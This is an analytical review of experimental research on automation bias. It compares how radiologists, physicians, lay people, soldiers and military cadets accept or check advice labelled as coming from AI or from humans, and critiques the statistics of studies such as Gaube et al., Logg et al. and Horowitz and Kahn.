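Weather forecasters now receive guidance from machine-learned models, which predict the weather from patterns in past data rather than by calculating the physics of the atmosphere. Since September 2025, according to *AICON* (2026), forecasters have compared one such model with the conventional models they already use. This is a sensible way to learn when the new guidance goes wrong, but it did not measure whether forecasters issued worse forecasts after following the model's errors.

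The maps from a machine-learned model can also look much like those from a conventional one, so forecasters may already know the data source even if the aid is new to them. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that forecasters value physically plausible output and recognisable weather patterns. They can check for both using their existing skill, but they may still accept a wrong forecast because it looks plausible or reject a correct one because it doesn't. In January 2025, the European model AIFS predicted an extremely rare snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than its conventional counterpart did. A forecaster who trusted only familiar patterns might well have dismissed that prediction.

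A new kind of radar display would be a better test of familiarity with a data source, because forecasters would have to learn what its colours and shapes mean. Published experiments that combine such a display with an aid that is sometimes wrong are hard to find.

Programmers who use AI to write code in a language they do not know are more like the photo analyst, because they understand software but cannot easily read the aid's suggestions. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 19 of 20 interviewees said they developed their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work. Three had started by delegating directly and changed their approach later. One had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could check what the program did, but not its code.

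Programmers can catch errors by running a program even when they cannot read its code, but an analyst with a single radar image has no similar check. Code that passes a test can still be insecure or hard to maintain. Fifteen of the interviewees said they learned about unfamiliar tasks by asking AI for explanations, while only six consulted documentation or other references. Someone who learns a language from an aid may learn the same incorrect rules that lead to the aid's errors, and would then have trouble noticing those errors.

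In the accompanying survey, 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verified AI-generated code. But the interviews and the survey both rely on self-reports, which proved unreliable among the pilots, and the researchers did not test whether anyone would accept wrong code.

### Ranking the evidence

A direct test needs established professionals, a data source that is new to them, an aid that is sometimes wrong, and results for the same people without the aid. Only the two radiology experiments with specialists meet all four conditions.

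| Source | Expert in | New data source | Wrong advice? | Did people follow it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues | Radiology | CT colonography | Yes | Probably, since false alarms rose; no clear difference from experienced readers | Direct |
| van Zelst and colleagues | Breast imaging | Automated 3D ultrasound | Yes | No overall rise in false alarms among three newcomers | Direct, very small |
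| Gastelum and colleagues, cooling towers | Nuclear fuel cycle | None; everyone knew photographs | Yes | Novices did, experts did not | Indirect |
| Stites and colleagues | Document classification | None | Yes | Yes, when the aid highlighted terms | Indirect |
| Matzen and colleagues | Radar images | Letter displays | No aid | Not applicable | Indirect, on skill only |
| *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training* | Mammograms | Breast MRI, for some readers | No aid | Not applicable | Indirect, on skill only |
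| *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* | Programming | Unfamiliar languages and tools | Not tested | Not tested | Indirect, self-reported |
| *AICON* | Weather forecasting | Mostly a new aid | Not tested | Not tested | Conjecture about deference |
| Gastelum and colleagues' prediction | Nuclear inspection | Unfamiliar equipment | Not tested | Not tested | Conjecture |

Boone and colleagues' experiment deserves the most weight, but it may understate the effect of unfamiliarity. Half of their experienced readers had interpreted fewer than 164 CT scans of the bowel, the number that novices in another study needed to match experienced readers at finding polyps. The newcomers also already knew a good deal about CT scans in general. An analyst who moves from photographs to radar has much more to learn, and neither direct test involved a change that large.

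## Do people check automated advice less than human advice?

An analyst who has just moved from photographs to radar can ask an experienced colleague about a bright speck instead of consulting an automated aid, but she will find the colleague's answer just as hard to judge. If she accepts wrong answers from both equally often, she relies too much on advice from any source, and replacing the aid with a person will not solve the problem. If she checks the colleague's answers more closely than the aid's, something about automation itself makes her less careful.

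Real aids and real colleagues are hard to compare because they differ in accuracy. If a colleague is right 70% of the time and an aid is right 90% of the time, it is sensible to check the colleague more often. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving all participants the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and labeling them as a machine's for some participants and a person's for others. If participants are assigned to the labels at random, any difference beyond chance comes from the label. The labels must also imply the same quality, or participants can reasonably infer that one adviser is better.

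Most of these experiments record whether people accept the advice, which is only indirect evidence of whether they checked it. A physician may accept a diagnosis after searching the scan carefully or without looking at it.

### Chest X-rays and two advice givers

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used this design with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant reviewed eight cases online, each with an X-ray, a short patient history, and advice in the form of findings and a diagnosis. Human experts prepared all the advice. It was right in six cases and wrong but plausible in the other two, which were picked at random for each participant.

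Some physicians read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the rest read that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the advice giver had a record "on par with experts in the field". For each case, the physicians rated on four seven-point scales how much they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted the advice giver, and whether they would consult it again. They also either accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight change, or replaced it with their own.

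| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rating points for the human label | 0.53 (p = 0.001) | 0.22 (p = 0.165) |
| Rating points lost when the advice was wrong | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Share of wrong diagnoses accepted (derived) | about 50% | about 62% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. Every physician saw two wrong diagnoses, so the share accepted is the percentage who accepted both plus half the percentage who accepted only one.

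Radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI, while the other physicians showed no clear preference. But labeling the advice as AI or human made no significant difference to the diagnoses of either group (p = 0.183 for the radiologists and 0.081 for the others). The study could have missed a modest effect, because the standard errors are consistent with the odds of a correct diagnosis differing between the labels by a factor of about two.

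Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses as "susceptible", which suggests a lasting trait, but chance could produce similar results. If every radiologist had accepted each wrong diagnosis with the same 50% probability, about 25% would have accepted both by chance and about 25% would have rejected both, which is close to what happened. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39% accepting both and 14% rejecting both, not far from the actual figures. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who was susceptible, as one would expect if luck explained most of the pattern.

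Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases that required the physician to know where readers often miss disease on chest X-rays: behind the heart and at the very top of the lungs. A physician who does not know about these blind spots has no reason to look there, whether a person or an automated system suggests another condition. These cases are the closest the experiment comes to addressing source familiarity, since knowing a scan's blind spots is part of knowing how to read it.

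Like Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, Gaube and colleagues' experiment did not measure how participants performed without advice. Gaube and colleagues also counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the physician then proposed another wrong one, so the physicians' true accuracy in those cases may have been lower than reported.

### Sceptical ratings, unchanged diagnoses

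The radiologists' scepticism about AI did not visibly affect what they did. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to matter, or that the ratings did not reflect the radiologists' real attitudes. Some radiologists may also have given the answer they thought was expected of them.

The first suggestion fits the rest of the data well. Radiologists rated wrong advice a full point lower than right advice, so they evidently noticed a problem, yet they accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. The label lowered their ratings by only about half a point, which would be unlikely to change many diagnoses when a difference twice as large left so many errors uncorrected.

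Two of the four questions were also about the adviser, not the patient. A radiologist may prefer to consult Dr. Johnson next time and still see nothing on this X-ray that contradicts CHEST-AI. Seeing a diagnosis may also draw her attention to the features that fit it, and Gaube and colleagues think this can happen whether the advice is labeled as human or AI. In 2001, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues wrote that they expected people to use a human's decisions as a mental shortcut, as they do with automated ones.

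A hospital therefore cannot assume that radiologists who say they are wary of AI will catch its errors. Zelnio and Fendley found a similar mismatch with radar images. The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was a somewhat better guide, since both groups felt less sure of the diagnoses they got wrong. A low confidence rating might be a useful reason to ask for a second reading.

### The expectation of a nearly perfect machine

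An older theory predicts that people will check machines less than humans at first and more later. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of terrain, each shown for three quarters of a second. Before the task, the experimenters told some students that they would see the decisions of a computerised "contrast detector", and others that they would see the previous participant's decisions. They also said that the helper was not perfect. On average, students expected the machine to make 14 errors in 200 (93% accuracy) and the human to make 46 (77%).

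Psychologists call the expectation that a machine is nearly always right a perfect automation schema. Someone with this expectation has little reason to check the machine, but also little tolerance for its mistakes. A person's mistakes are less surprising. The theory therefore predicts that people will rely heavily on a machine at first, then sharply lose trust in it once they see it fail.

Dzindolet and colleagues also found a social reason for treating human and automated advice differently. Students chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct answers or for their helper's. Among those with a human helper, 24 of 55 justified choosing their own answers by saying that they ought to rely on themselves, compared with 9 of 54 with an automated helper. Students apparently felt it was less fair to take credit for another person's work than for a machine's.

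These expectations depend on how expert the adviser is said to be. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) asked people to screen airline luggage with help from a human or an automated aid, described as either a "novice" or an "expert". People depended more on the "novice" aid than on the "novice" human. But when the "expert" aid made errors, they followed it significantly less than the "expert" human. They still always reported more trust in automation than in humans. The radiologists, by contrast, thought less of the AI but followed it about as often as human advice.

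On this theory, people might check automated advice less than human advice when the data is unfamiliar, but more when it is familiar. An analyst who misses the aid's errors on unfamiliar radar images could go on believing that the aid is nearly perfect, while a single absurd label on a photograph might make her stricter with the aid than with a colleague. Neither Dzindolet and colleagues nor Madhavan tested this.

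### When the human and the machine disagree

People sometimes have to choose between human and automated advice. In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards each other when their collision-warning systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller, and the planes collided.

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* uses this accident to introduce an experiment in which 126 students had to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map recommended one route and showed the locations of past bombs and enemy activity. An intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. Students who felt the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map was no different. Students who felt their workload was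 heavier trusted the map less.

These are correlations between questionnaire answers, since the researchers did not vary the risk or the workload. An earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes did vary the risk, and its 40 participants relied more on automation when the risk was higher. But Lyons and Stokes measured what people did, not whom they trusted, so the two results may not conflict. The advice also differed in more than its source, because students could compare the map's recommendation with the bomb sites in front of them but had to take the officer's word for his information.

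A later version, *Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn, 2019), varied the advisers' described expertise, following a method from Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007). Participants generally trusted the human more, and favored the machine only when it was described as far more expert. In this experiment, trust strongly predicted which adviser people followed.

Trust may predict behaviour better here because participants have to choose between advisers. The physicians in Gaube's study had only one adviser and could judge whether the diagnosis looked right. A preference for the human adviser shows that participants trusted the human's advice more, but not that they checked it less carefully.

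### Lay people and security professionals

The clearest evidence that people rely more on advice from machines than from other people comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice, and could then revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of earlier participants. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute the advice either to those participants or to an algorithm.

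The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the "algorithm" label and 0.30 with the "people" label. Logg and colleagues found gaps of similar size when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 versus 0.26). When 119 researchers who study decision-making predicted the results of the attraction experiment, on average they expected people to give the algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than other people's advice.

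The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so moving closer to the advice made participants more accurate, and the extra weight they gave the algorithm was not over-reliance. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the single person a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm a weight of about 1. They gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they followed the algorithm more than the person but underweighted it by a larger amount.

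Logg and colleagues also compared 301 people recruited online with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed the man's weight and made three forecasts, about sales of Tesla cars, sanctions over a cyberattack, and the start of Britain's formal exit from the European Union. The lay people again gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The lay people's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice came from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it came from people.

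This is only weak evidence that expertise hurts. Accuracy depended on three forecasts, and the advice for one was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to sanctions that were imposed just before the deadline. The professionals also differed from the online sample in other ways. For example, 67 of the 70 were men, and they rated how often they made forecasts at work at an average of only 3.7 on a seven-point scale.

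Logg's professionals also differed from Gaube's radiologists in being cautious about all advice. The radiologists were wary of AI in particular, and only in their ratings. One possible reason is that Logg's professionals, unlike the radiologists, had committed to an answer before they saw any advice.

### Soldiers and strike recommendations

Dzindolet and colleagues predicted in 2001 that soldiers in combat would more often ignore good automation than follow bad automation, because people put in more effort when an error could be fatal. They noted that some Gulf War soldiers told interviewers they had turned off their automated systems. Many legal scholars have since assumed instead that officers will approve whatever targets an AI recommends.

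Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested this assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of an AI system for recommending targets, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was largest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

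Shereshevsky concludes there was no evidence of automation bias in this setting, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine more than to a person. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because a soldier can approve fewer of an AI's targets than an officer's and still approve most of the AI's wrong ones.

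Participants may also have cared about more than accuracy. An officer who recommends a strike shares the blame if it kills civilians, but an AI cannot share blame. That would be a reason to prefer the officer even if both were equally likely to be right.

The experiment was also a survey with simulated decisions, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Real officers might have to approve targets much faster. To illustrate the scale, Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI that generates fifty a day. Someone who weighs a single strike carefully in a survey may be less careful with the fiftieth target of a shift.

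### Counting clicks

Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, measured checking more directly. They asked 87 people, mostly students at a US university, to pick the most useful columns from an unfamiliar 33-column dataset about online customers. Four of the five groups could request up to ten suggestions, seven relevant and three irrelevant. One of these groups read that the suggestions came from an AI, another that they came from a well-regarded human expert, and a third that they came from a group of analysts in their own organisation. The fourth read nothing about the source, and the fifth had no suggestions.

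The software recorded every interaction, including clicks. Narechania and colleagues defined verification as the increase in a person's interactions with the suggested columns after the suggestions appeared. They also calculated the share of all interactions that involved those columns.

| Median per person | AI | Expert | Group of analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in interactions with suggested columns | 31 | 14 | 12.5 |
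| Share of interactions with suggested columns | 36% | 23% | 19% |
| Suggestions requested | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Regret about relying on the suggestions (1 to 7) | 5 | 2 | 2 |

On the first two measures, people seem to have checked the AI's suggestions most, although only the difference between the AI and the group of analysts was statistically significant. But people requested more suggestions from the AI, so they had more suggested columns to click on. Dividing the median share of interactions by the median number of requests gives about 7% per suggestion for the AI, 8% for the expert and 6% for the group. These rough figures suggest that people did not examine each of the AI's suggestions much more closely than a human's.

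A click can also mean that someone is using a column rather than doubting it, because people had to select the columns they wanted and each selection counted as an interaction. Narechania and colleagues' main comparisons did not separate relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones, so they don't show whether the extra attention helped people reject bad advice.

The regret scores show the same kind of mismatch as the radiologists' ratings. People whose suggestions were labeled as AI asked for more of them and reported relying on them slightly more, but reported much more regret about relying on them, even though the suggestions were equally good under every label.

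### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Task | Human advice giver | When people saw the advice | Response to the automated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Diagnosing chest X-rays | Radiologist with an equal record | Before answering | Lower ratings from radiologists; no clear change in diagnoses |
| Logg and colleagues, lay people | Estimates and forecasts | Mostly other participants | After answering | More weight |
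| Logg and colleagues, professionals | Estimates and forecasts | Another person or forecasters | After answering | Little weight on any advice |
| Pearson and colleagues (2019) | Choosing a convoy route | Adviser who competed with the machine | Before answering | Less trust, unless the machine seemed far more expert |
| Narechania and colleagues | Choosing data columns | Expert or group of analysts | On request | More requests and more regret |
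| *Black Box Warfare* | Approving strikes | Intelligence officers | Before answering | Fewer approvals, until participants had more detail |

How the human adviser was described probably explains much of the disagreement. Logg's lay participants chose between trusting an "algorithm" and trusting people much like themselves, and they may reasonably have assumed that the algorithm was better. When the human was a radiologist or an intelligence officer, the preference for the machine disappeared or reversed. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants also gave nearly equal weight to the AI and a human expert.

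Stakes and the type of decision may matter too. Guessing a stranger's weight is a calculation with one right answer, and a mistake has no consequences. Approving a strike involves a moral judgment about how much harm is acceptable, which people may not want to leave to a machine. Castel and colleagues suggest instead that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves, according to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*. This does not fit the soldiers, who were deciding about other people's lives and preferred the human.

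How much people rely on advice of any kind seems to depend on whether they see it before or after answering. In Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments, students who saw the contrast detector's decision first erred on 27% of the photographs it got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Other students answered first, and 81% of those who learned that the detector was far more accurate still chose to be paid for their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on an aid when its answer comes first and neglect it when it comes second.

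The gap between 27% and 13% does not prove over-reliance, because sensible use of a good aid produces a gap too. The difference between the tasks also weakens the comparison, since choosing whose answers to be paid for is a different decision from judging a photograph. A better test would keep the task the same and change only the order.

Timing could still make people check automated advice less in practice, even if the label has no effect. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after they have reviewed a case, whereas software can display its diagnosis at the start. A colleague can also say how sure she is and answer questions. Experiments that show the same text on the same screen for both sources remove these differences to isolate the effect of the label. A radiologist might therefore treat CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson alike in an experiment but check the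 AI less at work, where she sees its answer before forming her own.

People also seem to pay more attention to the label when they have little other information. The soldiers preferred human officers until they had enough detail to assess the strike itself. In Spain's smaller experiment with simulated radar images, an aid's reputation affected compliance only when the images were noisy. Gaube's physicians all had an X-ray and a patient history, and the label hardly affected their diagnoses. The physicians with less training don't fit this explanation well, because they were less able to judge the X-rays but no more sensitive to the label than the radiologists.

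### Changing the data source and the label together

If labeling advice as human or automated matters more when people have little other evidence, it should matter more when the data source is unfamiliar. No published experiment appears to have tested this by varying both source familiarity and the advice giver.

Gaube and colleagues compared two levels of training and two labels, but everyone read chest X-rays, a kind of image both groups knew. Narechania and colleagues varied the label but used only a dataset that was new to everyone, with no familiar data for comparison. Logg and colleagues came close in one respect by giving security professionals a task outside their field as well as forecasts within it. But their main analysis pooled the tasks, and a photograph of a man is not an unfamiliar kind of data. The nine-country aircraft-identification experiment, which Resnick Samotin (2026)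 repeated with 236 West Point cadets, concerns people's knowledge of AI, not their practice with a kind of image.

A suitable experiment would give photo analysts both photographs and radar images with the same suggested labels, some of them wrong, and credit the labels at random to an aid or to an equally accurate colleague. The researchers would then compare the effect of the advice giver on the two data sources:

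extra deference to the aid = (aid − colleague on radar) − (aid − colleague on photographs)

Each term is the share of wrong labels that the analysts accept. Suppose they accept 30% of wrong labels on photographs, whether the labels come from the aid or the colleague. If they accept 60% from both on radar, the result is zero, which would mean that unfamiliar data make people defer to advice in general. If they accept 60% from the aid and 45% from the colleague, the result is 15 percentage points, so half of the aid's 30-point increase is specific to automation.

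## How does reliance change as people get to know the aid?

Familiarity with an aid can mean general knowledge of AI or experience using that particular aid, and an analyst can have either without the other. The two could have opposite effects on reliance. General knowledge of AI should lead her to expect errors, while years of seeing correct labels could lead her to stop looking for them.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

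Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from features such as wing and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

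Participants then completed ten test rounds, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could then change their answer. The adviser was described as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still going through it. The experimenters randomly chose the adviser, its description and whether its advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

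Horowitz and Kahn then scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions measured knowledge. Familiarity meant how much people had heard or read about AI, and experience meant programming and using applications they recognised as AI. The table shows how often their statistical model predicts people would switch after advice from the algorithm.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
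|---|---|---|---|
| AI background overall | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are somewhat averse to it, people who know a little over-rely on it, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

Reliance also depended on how the adviser was described. People changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they changed them more often for an algorithm than for a human. People with above-average trust in AI followed a well-tested algorithm much more than an untested one, while testing made little difference to those with less trust.

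### Why a switch is not an error

The switching rates in the table include both switches that corrected a mistake and switches that caused one. They are also averaged over all rounds, including those in which the advice matched the first answer, which should have been about half of the total. If nobody abandoned an answer that the advice supported, people switched in about 40% of disagreements at the lowest level of AI background, 50% at the peak and 32% at the highest level.

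The experiment was designed so that half of the recommendations were wrong, whichever adviser gave them and however well tested it was said to be. With only two possible answers, such advice was no better than a coin toss, so even 32% was too high for anyone who could tell the aircraft apart. But the participants did not know this, and anyone who read that an algorithm had been extensively tested would reasonably have expected it to be right more than half the time.

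Most participants also had little evidence of their own. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Following a supposedly well-tested algorithm is sensible for someone who does barely better than chance, and the people who switched least may have been the ones who misjudged the situation.

For participants who did poorly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn's appendix shows how many of their switches after the algorithm's advice corrected a wrong answer and how many spoiled a right one. The share of corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. If someone was right half the time at first and then switched at random, half of their switches would be corrections, so the people who knew more about AI seem to have chosen better moments to switch. This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps better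 than the rise and fall of the switch rate does, because it measures the quality of people's decisions more directly.

### How certain is the fall?

The fall in switching among the most knowledgeable people is less certain than the rise among beginners. For overall AI background, Horowitz and Kahn fitted a curve of this form, where b is the background score and the constant covers everything else in the model:

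log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

The curve peaks at b = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The average participant scored 0.23, and three quarters scored below about 0.31, so most people are on the rising part of the curve. If people with a score of 0 follow the algorithm 20% of the time, the formula gives 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, it gives about 19%, so the most knowledgeable people would follow the algorithm about as often as people who knew nothing about it.

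The raw switch rates also peak near the average score and then fall, so the downturn is not just a product of the formula. But very few people scored at the top of the scale. A score of 0.86 is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and only 25 of the 9,016 people in the final sample answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

The curve also compares different people at one point in time. Nobody followed beginners to see whether their reliance rose and then fell as they learned about AI.

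### The beginner's bubble

To explain the peak, Horowitz and Kahn draw on *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018). In four of its six studies, people learned tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at the start, but after a few cases they had formed theories full of errors, and their confidence surged. As later cases exposed the flaws, confidence levelled off and performance slowly improved. Confidence then began to rise again.

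Applied to AI, this "beginner's bubble" would mean that people who have read a few articles think they understand the technology and expect too much of it. People who have never heard of it would stay wary, and people who have built such systems would know how they fail.

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is plausible, but it needs a step that the zombie studies do not supply. The beginners in those studies were overconfident about their own diagnoses, which should make a person follow an aid *less*. For the explanation to work, beginners must overrate their understanding of AI, and this must lead them to overrate the algorithm's accuracy. The survey measured neither, but a simple check would be to ask people to guess their own quiz scores and the algorithm's accuracy.

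Some people with no AI background may also have switched rarely because they had little interest in the survey and clicked through without reconsidering their answers. If so, they would have ignored the human analyst just as often. Horowitz and Kahn fitted their curves only to rounds with the algorithm's advice, so the curves cannot distinguish an attitude to AI from an attitude to advice in general or to surveys.

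### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger. The cadets knew more about AI and changed their answers about half as often.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
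|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Switch rate, all advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switch rate, well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switch rate, adviser still in training | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switch rate, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switch rate, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easy rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
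| Rejected right AI advice, share of easy rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The overall switch rates are 23% and 14% in the paper's summary statistics, roughly double the figures in its text, but the cadets switched less according to both sets of figures.

The cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was and hardly at all to whether it was an AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given the descriptions, but it could not have made the cadets more accurate, because the well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. The civilians' switch rates did not differ significantly by either feature.

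General trust in AI cannot explain why the cadets switched less. They scored slightly higher than the civilians on the trust questionnaire (0.61 against 0.59) and were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits. However, they were more sceptical that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed with that statement, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

Kahn and colleagues seem to have calculated the rates of following wrong advice using every easy round with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. Each civilian had five easy rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to check the advice. About four ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, or roughly 1,560 in all, which is close to the denominator of 1,592 that they used. Since only about half of the advice was wrong, the civilians switched to about 18% of the wrong recommendations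 and the cadets to about 8%.

The rates of rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. With that denominator, they seem to count a cadet as rejecting the advice even if she had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch. This would make more accurate people look more averse to algorithms. The cadets may well have been more willing than the civilians to take good advice when they needed it, even though the two rates are almost the same.

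### Knowledge of AI or skill with aircraft?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education, including what they learn about AI, made them harder to mislead. But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which is familiarity with the data source rather than with the aid. People who are usually right have good reason to keep their own answers, regardless of what they know about AI.

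In the nine-country survey, skill mattered about as much as AI background. People who got none of the five practice aircraft right changed their answers in more than 25% of rounds with the algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

Horowitz and Kahn's curve gives little reason to attribute the cadets' behaviour to their knowledge of AI. The cadets' average score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve, so the curve predicts they would switch slightly *more* than the civilians. The raw rates, which peak earlier, would fit the cadets' behaviour better. The comparison is rough because Kahn and colleagues changed how they calculated the score.

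To separate these explanations, Kahn and colleagues held practice accuracy, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex constant. The gap remained, and their model predicted that civilians would follow 18.2% of wrong recommendations and cadets 8.3%. Neither AI background nor practice accuracy was a significant predictor once the model included whether a person was a civilian or a cadet. Taken at face value, this means something else about the cadets made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations.

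However, five practice aircraft are far too few to measure skill. A civilian who is right 52% of the time would, by luck, get at most one or at least four of the five right more than a third of the time. Luck alone would give the civilians' practice scores a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the actual figure was 0.25. Most of the variation was therefore probably noise, and adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of a difference in skill. Using fifty practice aircraft would have allowed a much better test, as would training a group of civilians until they identified aircraft as well as the cadets did.

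The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when far more people had used AI tools. The cadets were volunteers from a required course who earned a little course credit, and they may have tried harder.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) covers a study that did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, although the headline credits training. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

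People trained in AI can still rely on it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which AI-trained physicians could choose to consult a language model.

KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that a confident but wrong diagnosis lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with physicians who worked without the model. The trial's abstract, however, describes a comparison between recommendations with errors and recommendations without them. If the 14 points come from that comparison, they also include the lost benefit of correct advice. Every physician had the training, so the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

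### When the aid is nearly always right

Experience with a particular aid can affect reliance quite differently from knowledge of AI. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to look for a perfect T among ten letters, the rest of which had off-centre crossbars. Anyone can tell the two apart, so neither domain expertise nor AI background should matter much.

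In the first experiment, 37 people searched 120 images without an aid. They were right on 80% of the images and found about 74% of the targets. In the second, 208 people did the same task with a simulated aid that drew a box around anything it identified as a T. Six groups had aids that were right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the images. The aids' errors were split equally among boxes around the wrong letter, targets without a box, and images with both mistakes. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong but never learned whether their own answers were right.

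Overall accuracy rose steadily with the aid's accuracy, from 87% to 97%. But people with the most accurate aid were significantly more likely to accept a false box than people with the least accurate one. They only had to look at the letter inside the box, so it is hard to explain this unless they had stopped looking properly. The table gives more detail for three of the groups.

| | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 80% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
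|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| False boxes correctly rejected | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Unmarked targets found | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Unmarked targets overlooked, per person (derived) | 4.1 of 12 | 2.6 of 8 | 1.9 of 4 |
| Chance that an image without a box had a target (derived) | 25% | 17% | 8% |

Unmarked targets were by far the hardest errors to catch. In every group, people found fewer of them than people without an aid had found. This result is more striking because the second experiment, unlike the first, used workers with a record of high-quality work. Some of the improvement in overall accuracy may therefore come from the better workers rather than the aid.

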